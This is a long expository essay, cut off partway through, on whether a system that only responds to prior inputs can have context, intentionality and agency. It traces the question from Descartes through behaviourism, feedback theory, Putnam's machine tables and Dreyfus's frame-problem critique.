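# Whether a system that only responds to prior inputs can have context, meaning and agency

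## What the argument says, and three meanings of "only responds to prior inputs"

A long-running claim in the philosophy of mind is that a mechanism that only responds to prior inputs cannot understand its circumstances, mean anything by what it produces, or act on purpose. People have made this claim about clockwork, animals and computers, and lately about language models, programs that continue a text one small piece at a time. An *input-driven system* here means any system whose behaviour is said to be fixed by what has reached it from outside. The claim matters in practice because morality and the law treat voluntary behaviour differently from involuntary behaviour. Penguin Random House (2002) makes this point in its description of *Dynamics in Action*, a book on the subject by the philosopher Alicia Juarrero.

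The worry behind the argument is older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedo*, as Juarrero retells it, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution and complains that earlier philosophers recognised no causes except air, ether and water. That list leaves out his reasons for not escaping, which look like the real explanation of why he is still in his cell. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama put the problem in modern terms, asking how a goal, which lies in the future, could cause anything now, and whether a world of pure events has any room for meaning.

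In numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The system only responds to prior inputs.
2. What an input signifies depends on context that the input does not carry.
3. Behaviour is intentional action only if significance guides it.
4. So the system does not act intentionally.

This is a reconstruction, and the writers who held the view argued for it in their own ways. It has a gap, because the premise about context concerns a single input, while the premise about the system concerns inputs in the plural. A knock at the door carries no information about who is coming to dinner, but the conversation last week in which the host invited the guest did, and that conversation was also an input. The conclusion follows only with a further assumption, usually left unstated, that the system has no other way to get what a single input doesn't carry. Whether that is true depends heavily on what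 "only responds to prior inputs" means. The argument's other terms need defining first, since philosophers use several of them in ways that ordinary speakers don't.

### Context, aboutness and the wink

*Context* means the circumstances, past and present, on which the significance of an input depends. A knock at noon means a delivery if a parcel is due that day, while the same knock at four in the morning probably means trouble. Similarly, the rest of a sentence narrows down what a word in it could mean. Juarrero adds an example from genetics, where the surroundings of a short stretch of DNA affect how the organism uses it. Dependence on context is therefore very common, and it can occur without anyone understanding anything.

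Only some of the circumstances that matter have ever reached the system. If a dinner guest has decided not to come but told no one, the host can't learn this by remembering more. People have this limit as much as machines do, so the argument can't rest on it alone.

*Intentionality* is the philosopher's word for being about something. Beliefs, hopes, sentences and pictures all have it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, a woman called Ava can have a belief about the French politician Lionel Jospin without ever having seen him. A state of mind can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when a reader loves Anna Karenina. The word has misled many people because it sounds as if it refers to intentions. Intentions have intentionality, but so do fears and memories, and a person can believe that it is raining without intending anything.

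Sentences pose a problem for the view that only minds are about things, because a book has no mind but its sentences can be about absent people and places. The usual reply, as given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, is that sentences get their aboutness from the people who write and read them. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality. *Original* intentionality is aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and on this view the minds of writers and readers have it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, arguing that natural selection produced the "original" kind.

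Everyone can accept that machines have the borrowed kind. A railway timetable, for example, is about trains because people read it that way. The argument concerns whether anything in an input-driven system is about the world independently of how people interpret it, so that its content could affect what the system does and not only what its readers think.

*Intentional action* is behaviour guided by the content of the agent's own aims and beliefs, and the stock illustration is the difference between a wink and a blink. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one in an involuntary twitch and the other as a conspiratorial signal to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) retells the story in *The Interpretation of Cultures* and insists that the two movements are identical and would look the same on camera. For Geertz, winking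 is just contracting the eyelid on purpose where a public code makes that a signal, not a second act added to the contraction. Ryle then adds a third boy, who parodies the wink to amuse his friends and may rehearse the parody at home in front of a mirror. The eyelid makes the same movement every time, but the boy's purpose, the code, the audience and the preceding events vary.

The word "guides" in the definition matters because an intention can cause exactly the movement it is an intention to make without any action taking place. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber forms the intention to loosen his grip and so be rid of the weight and the danger, and the intention unnerves him so badly that his hand loosens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry concludes that he has performed no action. His intention had the right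 content and caused the right movement, but in the wrong way. Juarrero builds the missing requirement into her own definition, which counts behaviour as action only when it flows from a cognitive structure in virtue of that structure's meaningful content. So the premise about significance requires a meaningful state to cause a movement because of its meaning, and a causal link alone is not enough.

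*Agency* is the capacity to act, though definitions of it differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "standard conception", which goes back to Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe, on which a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally. Unintended actions also count if they depend on something intended. For example, a woman who turns on the light may alert a burglar she didn't know about, and alerting him is still something she did. The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when suitable beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way.

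Other philosophers require less for agency. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a notion of minimal agency that a bacterium can satisfy. A minimal agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm, and it need not represent the goal internally. An entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider's ordinary activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. The argument's conclusion concerns only intentional action, so a system to which it applied might still be an agent in the way a bacterium or a spider is.

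Another group, including Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor, holds that agency comes from a power to initiate. An agent with this power can start something spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent. On this view, a system that only responds to inputs initiates nothing and so lacks agency, and the premises about context and significance aren't needed. This is a different argument from the one in the numbered steps, and it depends on a special power of initiation that most philosophers of action don't accept.

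### A lamp with one button

Suppose a bedside lamp has a single button that turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Does the lamp only respond to prior inputs? The question could mean at least three things.

(a) **Memoryless.** Output = *f*(present input). The same input produces the same output every time.

(b) In a **stateful** system, the output and next state are a function *g* of the present input and present state. An *internal state* is a condition inside the system that makes it respond differently to the same input at different times.

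(c) A system is **history-determined** if its starting state, its input history and any random draws together fix its output. The *input history* is everything the system has received so far, in order.

An ordinary doorbell is memoryless, or nearly so. It rings the same way when somebody presses the button, even if nobody has touched it for a year. The lamp isn't memoryless, because *f*(press) would have to be "on" for one press and "off" for the next, and a function can't have two values for one argument. So the lamp is not a system that only responds to prior inputs in sense (a).

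The stateful description fits it exactly, and the whole of *g* takes two lines:

| Present state | Present input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | press | the lamp comes on | on |
| on | press | the lamp goes off | off |

The history-determined description also fits. If the lamp was off when it left the factory, it is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. More generally, if 0 stands for off and 1 for on, the present state is the remainder when *s*₀ + *n* is divided by 2, where *s*₀ is the starting state and *n* is the number of presses so far. Someone who knew the starting state and had counted every press could tell whether the lamp was on without seeing it.

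Chance makes less difference to this than one might expect. Suppose the button has a loose contact and works only nine times in ten. The tally of presses is now a poor guide by itself, but it is as good as before when combined with a record of which presses made contact. This is why the definition of (c) mentions random draws. A system's output can be unpredictable to everybody and still depend only on its starting state, its inputs and the random draws.

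So two people can both describe the lamp correctly and still disagree about whether it merely responds to its inputs. One can say no, because the lamp's state also matters, and the other can say yes, because the presses put it in that state.

### Turning states into histories

What goes for the lamp goes for every deterministic stateful system, and the proof is only a matter of substitution. Let *s*₁ be the starting state, let *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on be the inputs in order, and let *N* be the part of *g* that yields the next state. Then:

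- *s*₂ = *N*(*x*₁, *s*₁)
- *s*₃ = *N*(*x*₂, *s*₂) = *N*(*x*₂, *N*(*x*₁, *s*₁))
- *s*₄ = *N*(*x*₃, *s*₃) = *N*(*x*₃, *N*(*x*₂, *N*(*x*₁, *s*₁)))

The rightmost expression in each line contains only one state, the starting one. The same substitution works at every later step, so the present state is always a function of the starting state and the inputs since. The output depends on the present input and the present state, so it is also a function of the starting state and the input history, as reading (c) requires. If the system involves chance, *N* takes the random draw as an additional argument and the substitution works the same way.

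The conversion also works in the other direction. We can treat any history-determined system as a stateful one by defining its state as the complete record of the inputs it has received. This satisfies the definition, but the state then grows forever. The lamp doesn't need such a record. Its state doesn't have to distinguish three presses from forty-one, because after either number the lamp will respond in the same way to any further inputs.

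This suggests a way to define states from histories that requires fewer states. Two histories are equivalent if, whatever inputs come next, the outputs from then on are the same. The system needs only one state for each class of equivalent histories. The lamp needs two states, one for the odd histories and one for the even ones. A turnstile that displays the total number of people who have passed through it needs a separate state for every number, so no device with a finite number of states could do its job forever.

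In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem about machines that read a string of symbols and output yes or no. A machine with finitely many states can do a sorting job if and only if the job divides the possible strings into finitely many such classes, and the smallest machine that can do it has exactly one state per class. On this view, a state keeps only what can make a difference to the future from a history.

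The conversion does lose information about a system's internal workings. The lamp could contain a latch that flips between two positions, or a counter that tallies every press and lights the bulb whenever the total is odd. The counter passes through many internal states where the latch has only two, yet the relation between presses and light is the same in both lamps. Reading (c) concerns only that relation. It leaves open how a system retains its past, what its parts are doing, and whether anything inside it is about anything. Someone who thinks these matters decide whether a system acts can accept every step of the substitution without weakening their position.

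### The dilemma

The argument is strong on the memoryless reading. A doorbell responds to every press in the same way. If a press signifies one thing today and another tomorrow, and nothing in the press itself carries the difference, then the difference cannot affect what the doorbell does. The argument's unstated assumption, that the system has no other way of getting what the input lacks, is true of the doorbell. Given that intentional action requires significance to partly guide what the system does, the doorbell doesn't act intentionally, as one would expect.

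Hardly anything of interest is memoryless in the way a doorbell is. An animal that gets tired or learns from a burnt paw is not memoryless, and neither is a computer with a working memory. Even the lamp is not. We can think of a press in a dark room as a request for light and a press in a bright room as a request for darkness. The press is the same, but the lamp gives each person what they wanted because its response also depends on whether it is already on. This is a very thin sort of sensitivity to context, and it doesn't show that the lamp understands requests. But it does mean that the argument doesn't apply to the lamp if "only responds to prior inputs" means (a).

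Retreating to (b) isn't enough, because a defender who says that the system responds only to its inputs and its state still has to explain why the state can't supply the context. The tempting answer is that the state is itself only a product of earlier inputs and the starting condition, which is reading (c).

On reading (c), the history-determined reading, the first premise covers lamps, computers and animals, as its defenders wanted. It may also cover the boy who winks. He winks because he learnt the code, because the friend across the room is in on the joke, because of what the two of them said that morning, and because of the temperament he was born with. If constitution and past, with or without some chance, fix everything that human beings do, then human beings are history-determined and respond only to prior inputs, in the same sense as the lamp. The argument would then prove that nobody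 has ever winked. A few people might accept that, but most will conclude that a history-determined system can act intentionally, in which case the first premise on reading (c) can't disqualify the machine.

The "if" in that paragraph is disputed. Philosophers who believe in an irreducible power of initiation deny that constitution, past and chance settle what a person does. On their view, human beings fall outside reading (c), and the dilemma doesn't arise in this form. But critics since C. D. Broad in 1952 have objected that if a persisting agent causes an action, rather than something happening in the agent, it is a mystery why the action comes when it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by far the most widely accepted framework instead treats an action as an event with the right history of causes in other events. For those who accept this framework, a causal past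 is part of what makes a movement an action, and the only question is which kind of past is required.

So a defender who wants the conclusion to hold for machines but not for people has to identify a further difference between kinds of history-dependent system, which the numbered steps don't provide. The difference must distinguish the lamp from the boy. It should also have something to do with significance, since otherwise it would be the basis for a separate objection to machines with the same conclusion. And it can't just be that the boy has a mind, since that is what's in dispute.

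Dependence on history, however rich, seems unlikely to be enough for agency. Juarrero points out that a snowflake's structure carries information about the conditions in which it formed, yet no one thinks snowflakes act. She suggests that the further difference involves self-organisation, in which interacting parts form a whole that then regulates them.

Barandiaran and Rama observe that intentional behaviour can succeed or fail, and go better or worse. If the friend takes the boy's wink for a twitch, the wink has failed by the standard of what the boy was trying to do. A lamp that stays dark after a press has also failed, but the standard seems to belong to the person who wanted light, or to the manufacturer who promised it. If nobody wanted anything from the lamp, it is hard to see how a broken one would be doing worse than a working one. The defender therefore has to say what a system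 would need in order to fail by a standard of its own, and show that the machines in question lack it.

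## From Descartes's machines to internal states (1637 to 1967)

In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes, in *Discourse on the method*, asked how anyone could tell a person from a machine built to look and move like one. He thought the machine might speak, and even respond to touch with fitting words, asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place and crying out in pain if you touched it in another. But he couldn't conceive of a machine that arranged its words differently to suit the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, which he thought even the dullest people could do.

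His second test helps explain the first. A machine might do some things better than a person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others. It would need a specially arranged part for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation.

This is already an argument about context. The question "And the other one?" may be about a shoe or a kidney, depending on what the speakers have just been discussing, so a machine with one fixed reply to those words will sometimes get it wrong. Giving it more fixed replies doesn't help unless something other than the words alone determines which one it uses.

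Descartes could answer that a builder might add a part for any given situation, but could never add enough parts for all of them. Arithmetic supports him. If each turn allowed only twenty possible remarks, there would be 3.2 million different conversations of five remarks and about ten trillion of ten. Descartes called such a machine "morally" impossible, which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, not contradictory. The philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine that simply stores a reply for every possible conversation.

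The weak step in Descartes's argument is the assumption that a machine needs a separate part for every case. In 1642, five years after the *Discourse*, Blaise Pascal began work on an adding machine with numbered wheels that carried from one column to the next. Six wheels with ten positions each can hold a million totals. Turning the units wheel by three gives a different result for each total, because the result depends on the number already there. The number of parts in a machine therefore needn't grow with the number of situations it can deal with. Adding is very different from conversation, though, and in the seventeenth century nobody had much reason to think that the same principle would apply to both.

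Descartes accepted that experience could change how a machine responds. In a letter of 1630 he told his friend Marin Mersenne that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away when it next heard the music, and he believed that dogs were machines. But he denied that any collection of such dispositions could do what reason does. His argument is strongest against a machine whose replies are fixed, like the one that cries out when touched, and much weaker against a machine in which one stored condition can alter the response to thousands of different inputs.

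### The reflex arc and the walking cat

Descartes also described how a body pulls its foot away from a fire. In his account, the heat tugs a thread inside the nerve, the thread opens a pore in the brain, and a fine fluid flows down to the muscles. Nineteenth-century physiologists dropped the fluid but kept the route, which they called the reflex arc. It runs in along a sensory nerve, through the spinal cord or brain, and out along a motor nerve. In 1863 the Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov proposed that a thought is also a reflex, one whose final movement the brain has inhibited.

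The American philosopher John Dewey attacked this model in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896). He took a stock example from William James, in which a child sees a candle, reaches for it and gets burnt. On the usual account, the light is a stimulus and reaching is the response, then the burn is a new stimulus and pulling the hand away is a new response. Dewey objected that the episode starts with the child looking, not with a sensation of light, and that how she holds her head and moves her eyes helps determine what she sees. As she reaches, her sight guides her arm, and the movement of her arm changes what she sees. After the burn, she sees the candle as something that hurts. Dewey concluded that stimulus and response are phases of one continuous circuit, and that calling something a "stimulus" describes its role in that circuit.

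Mead (1900) developed the example in *Suggestions Toward A Theory of the Philosophical Disciplines*. In his version, the child has burnt his fingers on a bright moving object before, but he has also played with bright objects, so he has at least two conflicting tendencies when he sees the candle. The brightness stands out as something to attend to only when these tendencies conflict, because the child then has to work out which sort of bright thing this is.

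Dewey's own example of context was a loud noise, which is a different experience for someone reading, someone hunting, and someone keeping watch alone at night. The example doesn't quite rule out a memoryless account. The hunter sees trees and the reader sees a page, so a defender can say that their total inputs differ and that the noise is only part of them. The candle is harder for such an account to explain, because the same flame in the same room leads a child to reach for it on Monday and to be cautious on Tuesday, and the difference lies in the child. The child could still be a mechanism, since an engineer could build a camera that turns to follow a light and a memory that records which lights were hot.

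The physiologist Thomas Graham Brown more directly tested the idea that walking is a chain of reflexes, in which the sensations produced by one step set off the next. In experiments he published in 1911, he cut the spinal cords of cats to disconnect the brain from the part of the cord that controls the hind legs. He also cut the dorsal roots, the nerve bundles that carry sensations from those legs to the cord, and then recorded two opposing ankle muscles. The muscles still contracted in alternation, one bending the joint and the other straightening it, as they do in stepping.

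He suggested a mechanism with two groups of nerve cells, one for bending and one for straightening, each of which suppresses the other while it is active. The active group gradually tires and suppresses the other less, until the other takes over and tires in turn. The output can therefore alternate while the input stays constant, because the cells' fatigue is an internal state that changes over time. A memoryless system cannot do this, because *f* has only one value for an unchanging input.

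These experiments refuted the claim that sensory signals from the moving legs are necessary to time each step, though later work has found that such signals extensively modify the rhythm when an animal walks normally. The experiments didn't show that the cord needs no stimulation at all, a question closer to later research on spontaneous behaviour in flies. They also didn't show that the rhythm has a purpose, since a cat with a severed spinal cord isn't walking to a destination when its ankle muscles contract in turn.

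According to Jones, Tansey and Stuart (2011), in *Thomas Graham Brown (1882–1965)*, scientists largely ignored Graham Brown's work on locomotion until the 1960s, when the neuroscientist Anders Lundberg championed and extended it. Meanwhile, psychologists built a science of learning on connections between stimuli and responses.

### What the rats had learned

Stimulus-response psychology held that training strengthens or weakens a link between a stimulus and a response. Edward Thorndike's law of effect added that rewards strengthen the link. On a simple version of this view, a rat that learns a maze acquires a habit of turning left at one junction and right at the next, and it acquires the habit because food follows.

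Edward Tolman, a psychologist at the University of California, thought this missed most of what rats learn. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze with fourteen junctions, and the two men counted each rat's wrong turns every day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

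*Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) explains that if learning requires reward, the late-fed rats should have shown no improvement until day 11 and then improved slowly, as the always-fed rats had in their first few days. Instead, their errors fell sharply from one day to the next, and they soon did as well as the always-fed rats, then slightly better. They had discovered the food only after finishing the run on day 11, so by day 12 they had received a single meal in the maze, too little to stamp in the correct turn at fourteen junctions. Tolman concluded that they had learnt the maze while wandering through it, and that the food gave them a reason to use what they knew. He called this latent learning.

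This rules out the memoryless reading, as does any learning. More interestingly, it shows that an internal state can make almost no difference to present behaviour. On day 10 a late-fed rat was still making many errors, so someone watching it might not have guessed how much it had learnt. Its state showed only in what it did once there was food. Myhill and Nerode later made this way of distinguishing states precise. In their test, two histories count as different if the same later input would get a different response after each.

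Another experiment with rats isolates the effect of the past more clearly. Ormrod describes a study by Elliott in which some rats ran a maze for bran mash and others for sunflower seeds, which rats like less. On the tenth day Elliott switched the bran-mash rats to seeds. After discovering the change, they slowed down and ran even more slowly than the rats that had received seeds from the start. Both groups were now getting the same reward in the same maze, so the difference had to come from what they had received before. Tolman proposed that the switched rats expected something better.

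Textbooks often overstate what the latent learning experiments showed, presenting them as the defeat of behaviourism. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks. He found errors including the claims that these experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results. The rats without food improved somewhat, as Ormrod notes, so perhaps something else was rewarding them, such as being taken out of the maze.

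Clark Hull, the most ambitious of the stimulus-response theorists, had the materials for such an explanation. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how he put "intervening variables" between stimulus and response, including habit strength, drive and incentive, and tied each of them to observable events. A simplified form of his later theory is

*E* = *H* × *D* × *K*

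where *E* is the tendency to make a response, *H* is habit strength, *D* is drive (here hunger) and *K* is incentive. Let *D* be 1 throughout. If ten days of small rewards have raised *H* to 0.8 but *K* is only 0.2, then *E* is 0.16 and the rat performs poorly. Finding food might raise *K* to 0.9, and *E* jumps to 0.72 overnight. A rat new to the maze, with an *H* of 0.1, would reach only 0.09 with the same incentive. The numbers are invented, but they show how a behaviourist equation can produce a sudden improvement.

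Tolman and Hull both put something inside the rat, though they disagreed about what it was. *Place vs. Response Learning* retells a story from James McGaugh, one of Tolman's students, who remembered him saying in a lecture that psychologists must insert at least an "O", for organism, between the S and the R. Tolman added that the R should become a B, since what occurs is behaviour and not muscle twitches, and with a sly grin he called the result the "SOB" theory. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Tolman credits him with exposing an "essential vagueness" in the belief that every learned association connects a stimulus with a response. That seems right, because once a theory has habits, drives and incentives that multiply one another, it's no longer obvious what the word "connection" rules out.

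Tolman also claimed that rats form a *cognitive map*, a grasp of how places lie in relation to one another. In 1946 he, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked the route and offered eighteen other alleys. A habit of running down the old alley should have carried over to the alleys next to it, but few rats chose those. The most common choice was an alley that led roughly straight to where the food had been. However, a lamp near the food shone throughout, and a rat that headed for the lamp would have made much the same choice. The evidence for an internal state is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the state was a map.

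Historians also disagree about how much of a mind Tolman meant to attribute to his rats. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading his 1948 paper on maps through later cognitive psychology badly distorts its meaning. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) also calls such a reading of his early talk of purposes and expectations anachronistic, but adds that his ambiguous prose encouraged it.

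### Serial order and stimulus control

Even if a rat's habits change over weeks, each turn in the maze might still be a response to what the rat has just sensed. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who studied the brain, attacked this idea in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951). He rejected the theory that a skilled sequence is a chain in which the sensation of each movement triggers the next.

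One of Lashley's objections was speed. A pianist's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second in a passage where the order keeps changing, and he thought this left no time for the sensation from one stroke to trigger the next.

He also argued that the same element can have many different successors. In spelling "banana", for example, the letter *a* is followed by *n* the first two times and by nothing the third. If the next step depended only on the last letter, the speller would have to both write *n* and stop after *a*. Using the last two or three letters doesn't fix this, because *na* and *ana* each come before an *n* and also before the end. The speller needs the last four letters to determine every step. A defender can keep the chain by letting each link depend on more of the past, but must then concede that the speller has to retain something beyond the latest sensation.

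Slips of the tongue suggested to Lashley that speakers also prepare what comes later. Someone who says "our queer old dean" instead of "our dear old queen" has produced the *qu* two words early, so it must already have been active in some form when the sentence began. Lashley concluded that a plan for the whole sequence arranges its parts.

Listeners have a related problem, because the context that settles a word's meaning may come after it. Lashley read his audience a sentence about "rapid righting" with an uninjured hand, which sounds like "rapid writing" until the end of the sentence mentions a capsized canoe. The listener has to remember the sound, or a revisable interpretation of it, for several seconds. Lashley still believed that the brain is a physical mechanism, but he thought it was constantly active, so that any input reaches a system with activity already under way.

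Language was also the subject of the most famous attack on behaviourism, the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*. Skinner had proposed to explain what people say with concepts from his laboratory, such as stimulus control. This concept is fairly clear when a pigeon pecks a key only when a light is on. Skinner also applied it outside the laboratory, for example to a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". He held that subtle properties of the painting control this response.

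Chomsky asked what happens if the person says something else, such as that the picture clashes with the wallpaper, that it is hanging too low, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could answer that a different property of the painting controlled each remark, but the psychologist has to hear the remark before he can tell which property was the stimulus. The account therefore fits any remark and can't predict which one the person will make. Chomsky added that such stimuli are no longer part of the physical world outside the speaker, since something about the speaker determines which property is the stimulus.

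If Skinner identifies the stimulus before the response, by its physical properties, then stimulus control is a testable hypothesis, but ordinary conversation refutes it, because people say different things in front of the same picture. If he identifies the stimulus only after the response, nothing could refute stimulus control, but it no longer explains the response.

Defending Skinner in 1970, Kenneth MacCorquodale replied that Skinner never claimed that the painting alone determines the remark. The remark also depends on the audience, the speaker's present needs and everything that listeners have rewarded in the past, and an experimenter can vary some of these and see what changes. This is a fair account of Skinner, and Jensen also considers it an error to call him a psychologist of stimulus-response associations. But the reply saves the theory by making the remark depend on the speaker's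 whole history, which replaces the memoryless reading with the history-determined one. There must then be some way for that history to affect what the speaker says now, and Chomsky complained that Skinner had no worthwhile account of the structure inside the speaker that does this.

In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky returned to Descartes's observation that ordinary speech suits the situation although no stimulus controls it. He thought a grammar could describe the knowledge that makes such speech possible, but that no one had explained how people use this knowledge to say something appropriate.

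### Feedback as purpose

These critics had all found the same kind of failure. The burnt child, the spinal cat, the pianist and the visitor in front of the painting can each respond differently to the same input, which a memoryless account doesn't allow. Adding an internal state removes the contradiction in every case, and a machine can have an internal state. The evidence therefore counted against the memoryless model of a mechanism, but it didn't show that people and animals aren't mechanisms.

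In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that machines could have purposes, even though purpose seems to depend on a future that doesn't exist yet. They called behaviour purposeful when it is directed at a final condition in which the object reaches some definite relation to another object or event. They explained such behaviour by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the next movement. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship's engines works this way.

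A simple version of the mathematics shows why no pull from the future is necessary. If *x* is the present position, *G* is the goal and *k* is the strength of the correction, then

next *x* = *x* + *k*(*G* − *x*)

and the remaining error shrinks or grows by a factor of 1 − *k* at each step. When *k* is 0.5, an error of 16 becomes 8, then 4, then 2. When *k* is 2.2 the factor is −1.2, so an error of 10 becomes −12 and then 14.4, and the system swings past the goal by more each time. The three authors compared this sort of failure with what happens to some patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because their hand swings more and more widely as they lift it to their mouth.

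With *G* fixed, this rule is memoryless because the correction depends only on the present position. The system homes in on its goal because each correction changes the next input, much as in Dewey's circuit. Purposeful behaviour in this sense therefore doesn't require an internal memory, although the more impressive kinds do. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow noted that a cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Unless the cat can see the mouse's speed directly, it has to remember at least one earlier sighting to estimate that place. If the mouse was 3 metres along the wall a moment ago and is at 5 metres now, a straight-line guess puts it at 7 metres next.

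The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that purposes can concern things that aren't there. A cat may crouch for an hour in front of a hole with no mouse in it. There is then no mouse for the cat to move into any relation with, and no signal from a mouse to guide it. The definition seems to give the cat's behaviour no purpose, or the wrong one, such as crouching near a hole.

The natural reply is to put the goal inside the system. A thermostat set to 30 degrees keeps the boiler on in a draughty room that never gets above 20. The 30-degree room doesn't exist, but the setting does, and the thermostat controls the boiler by comparing the room's temperature with that setting. Similarly, some state of the cat could set the standard that its surroundings have failed to meet. This answers the objection about missing objects, but it raises the question of what would make a state of the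 cat concern mice. The thermostat's dial is marked "30" because a manufacturer printed the number there, and the theory of feedback doesn't explain the cat's case.

### Putnam's machine table

By the 1960s philosophers had a general way to describe systems with internal states. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 how to specify a computing machine by a table that gives, for each state and input, what the machine does and which state it enters next. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in a series of papers, including *Psychological Predicates* (1967), that mental states are states of this kind. Philosophers call this view machine-state functionalism.

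A ticket gate that costs two coins shows what this means. It has a coin slot and a cancel button.

| Present state | Someone inserts a coin | Someone presses cancel |
|---|---|---|
| A | no output; go to B | no output; stay in A |
| B | the gate opens; go to A | one coin comes back; go to A |

State B may be the position of a lever in one gate and the charge on a capacitor in another. The table doesn't specify this. It defines B as the state that the gate enters when somebody inserts a coin in state A, and in which another coin opens the gate and the cancel button returns a coin. This definition mentions A, and the definition of A mentions B, but they aren't viciously circular, because the table defines both states at once by how they relate to each other and to the inputs and outputs.

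Putnam argued that pain and other mental states are like B, except that the tables are vastly larger and give probabilities instead of certainties. He was arguing against two rival views. One was that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. Putnam replied that its defenders would have to find one physical state shared by people, reptiles and octopuses, whose brains differ greatly, and by any creature on another planet that can feel pain. Physically different systems can share a functional state, as the lever and capacitor show.

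Putnam's other rivals identified pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways. In *Brains and Behavior*, an essay from earlier in the decade, he imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. Belief poses a similar difficulty for his rivals' view. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but not if she wants to get wet or thinks the umbrella is broken. The belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other states. This is what we should expect if, as Putnam held, mental states are defined partly by their relations to one another.

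The argument about context also has a functionalist answer. When a listener hears the word "rain" on the radio, one of her internal states may carry information that the word doesn't, such as that she left her washing outside an hour ago. Her response then depends on both the word and the state, and an engineer could in principle write down how.

In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out a technical flaw in Putnam's proposal. A machine of the sort he described is in exactly one state of its table at a time, whereas a person can simultaneously have a headache, believe that it is raining and want lunch. Later functionalists dealt with this by treating mental states as interacting parts of an overall state.

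A larger difficulty is that having a table doesn't distinguish creatures with minds from anything else. Putnam himself remarked that everything fits some table under some description. The gate in state B will open for one more coin, but it would be strange to say that it believes somebody has paid half the fare. The account therefore depends on which tables belong to creatures with minds. To avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain, Putnam added the condition that a thing that feels pain can't have parts that each have the kind of organisation needed to feel pain. He treated the rest as an empirical hypothesis and left it to psychologists to find the right kind of table.

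## Three arguments that following rules is not understanding (1972 to 1981)

A machine table lets a computer's past affect its responses, and a program can go further by storing facts and consulting them whenever an input arrives. Between 1972 and 1981 the American philosophers Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Ned Block each argued that a machine could do all this without understanding anything.

### Dreyfus on relevance

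In the 1960s Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Marvin Minsky headed the artificial intelligence laboratory. As Dreyfus recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Minsky was convinced that a few million facts about objects and their uses would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing the facts would be easier than getting the machine to pick out the ones relevant to a given situation. In 1972 he published a book attacking artificial intelligence that drew on this worry.

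One version of the difficulty is the *frame problem*, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. When something in the world changes, a system has to work out which of its beliefs the change leaves untouched. Suppose a household robot moves a birthday cake from a high shelf to a low table. It can keep its belief about the price of flour, but it has to revise its belief about where the cake is. It should also give up its belief that the cake is safe from the dog, although it has done nothing to the dog. Checking every belief after every movement would take far too long, and a rule for checking only the relevant ones would need a way to identify them.

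McCarthy and Hayes addressed a narrower problem in formal logic. The statement that the robot moved the cake doesn't imply that the cake is still pink, so a programmer has to add that moving things doesn't change their colour. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, the programmer could need nearly 100,000 such additions. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. But somebody still has to supply the connection between low tables and dogs, and philosophers usually have this wider problem in mind. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can, without magic, be sensitive to relevance that depends on context.

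Minsky suggested giving the computer descriptions of typical situations, such as going to a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Confusingly, he called these descriptions "frames" as well. Dreyfus replied that the computer would then need a way to recognise which situation it was in. If it did this by using another frame, the same problem would come up again:

1. What a fact signifies depends on the context. Candles on a table suggest one thing at a birthday party and another in a power cut.
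2. So the program needs a rule for the context, such as "at a birthday party, expect someone to blow out the candles".
3. To apply this rule it has to recognise a birthday party, perhaps by the cake and the wrapped presents.
4. But what those signify also depends on context, since a shop window in December may contain both.
5. So the program needs a rule for telling parties from shop windows, and it has to recognise when that rule applies.

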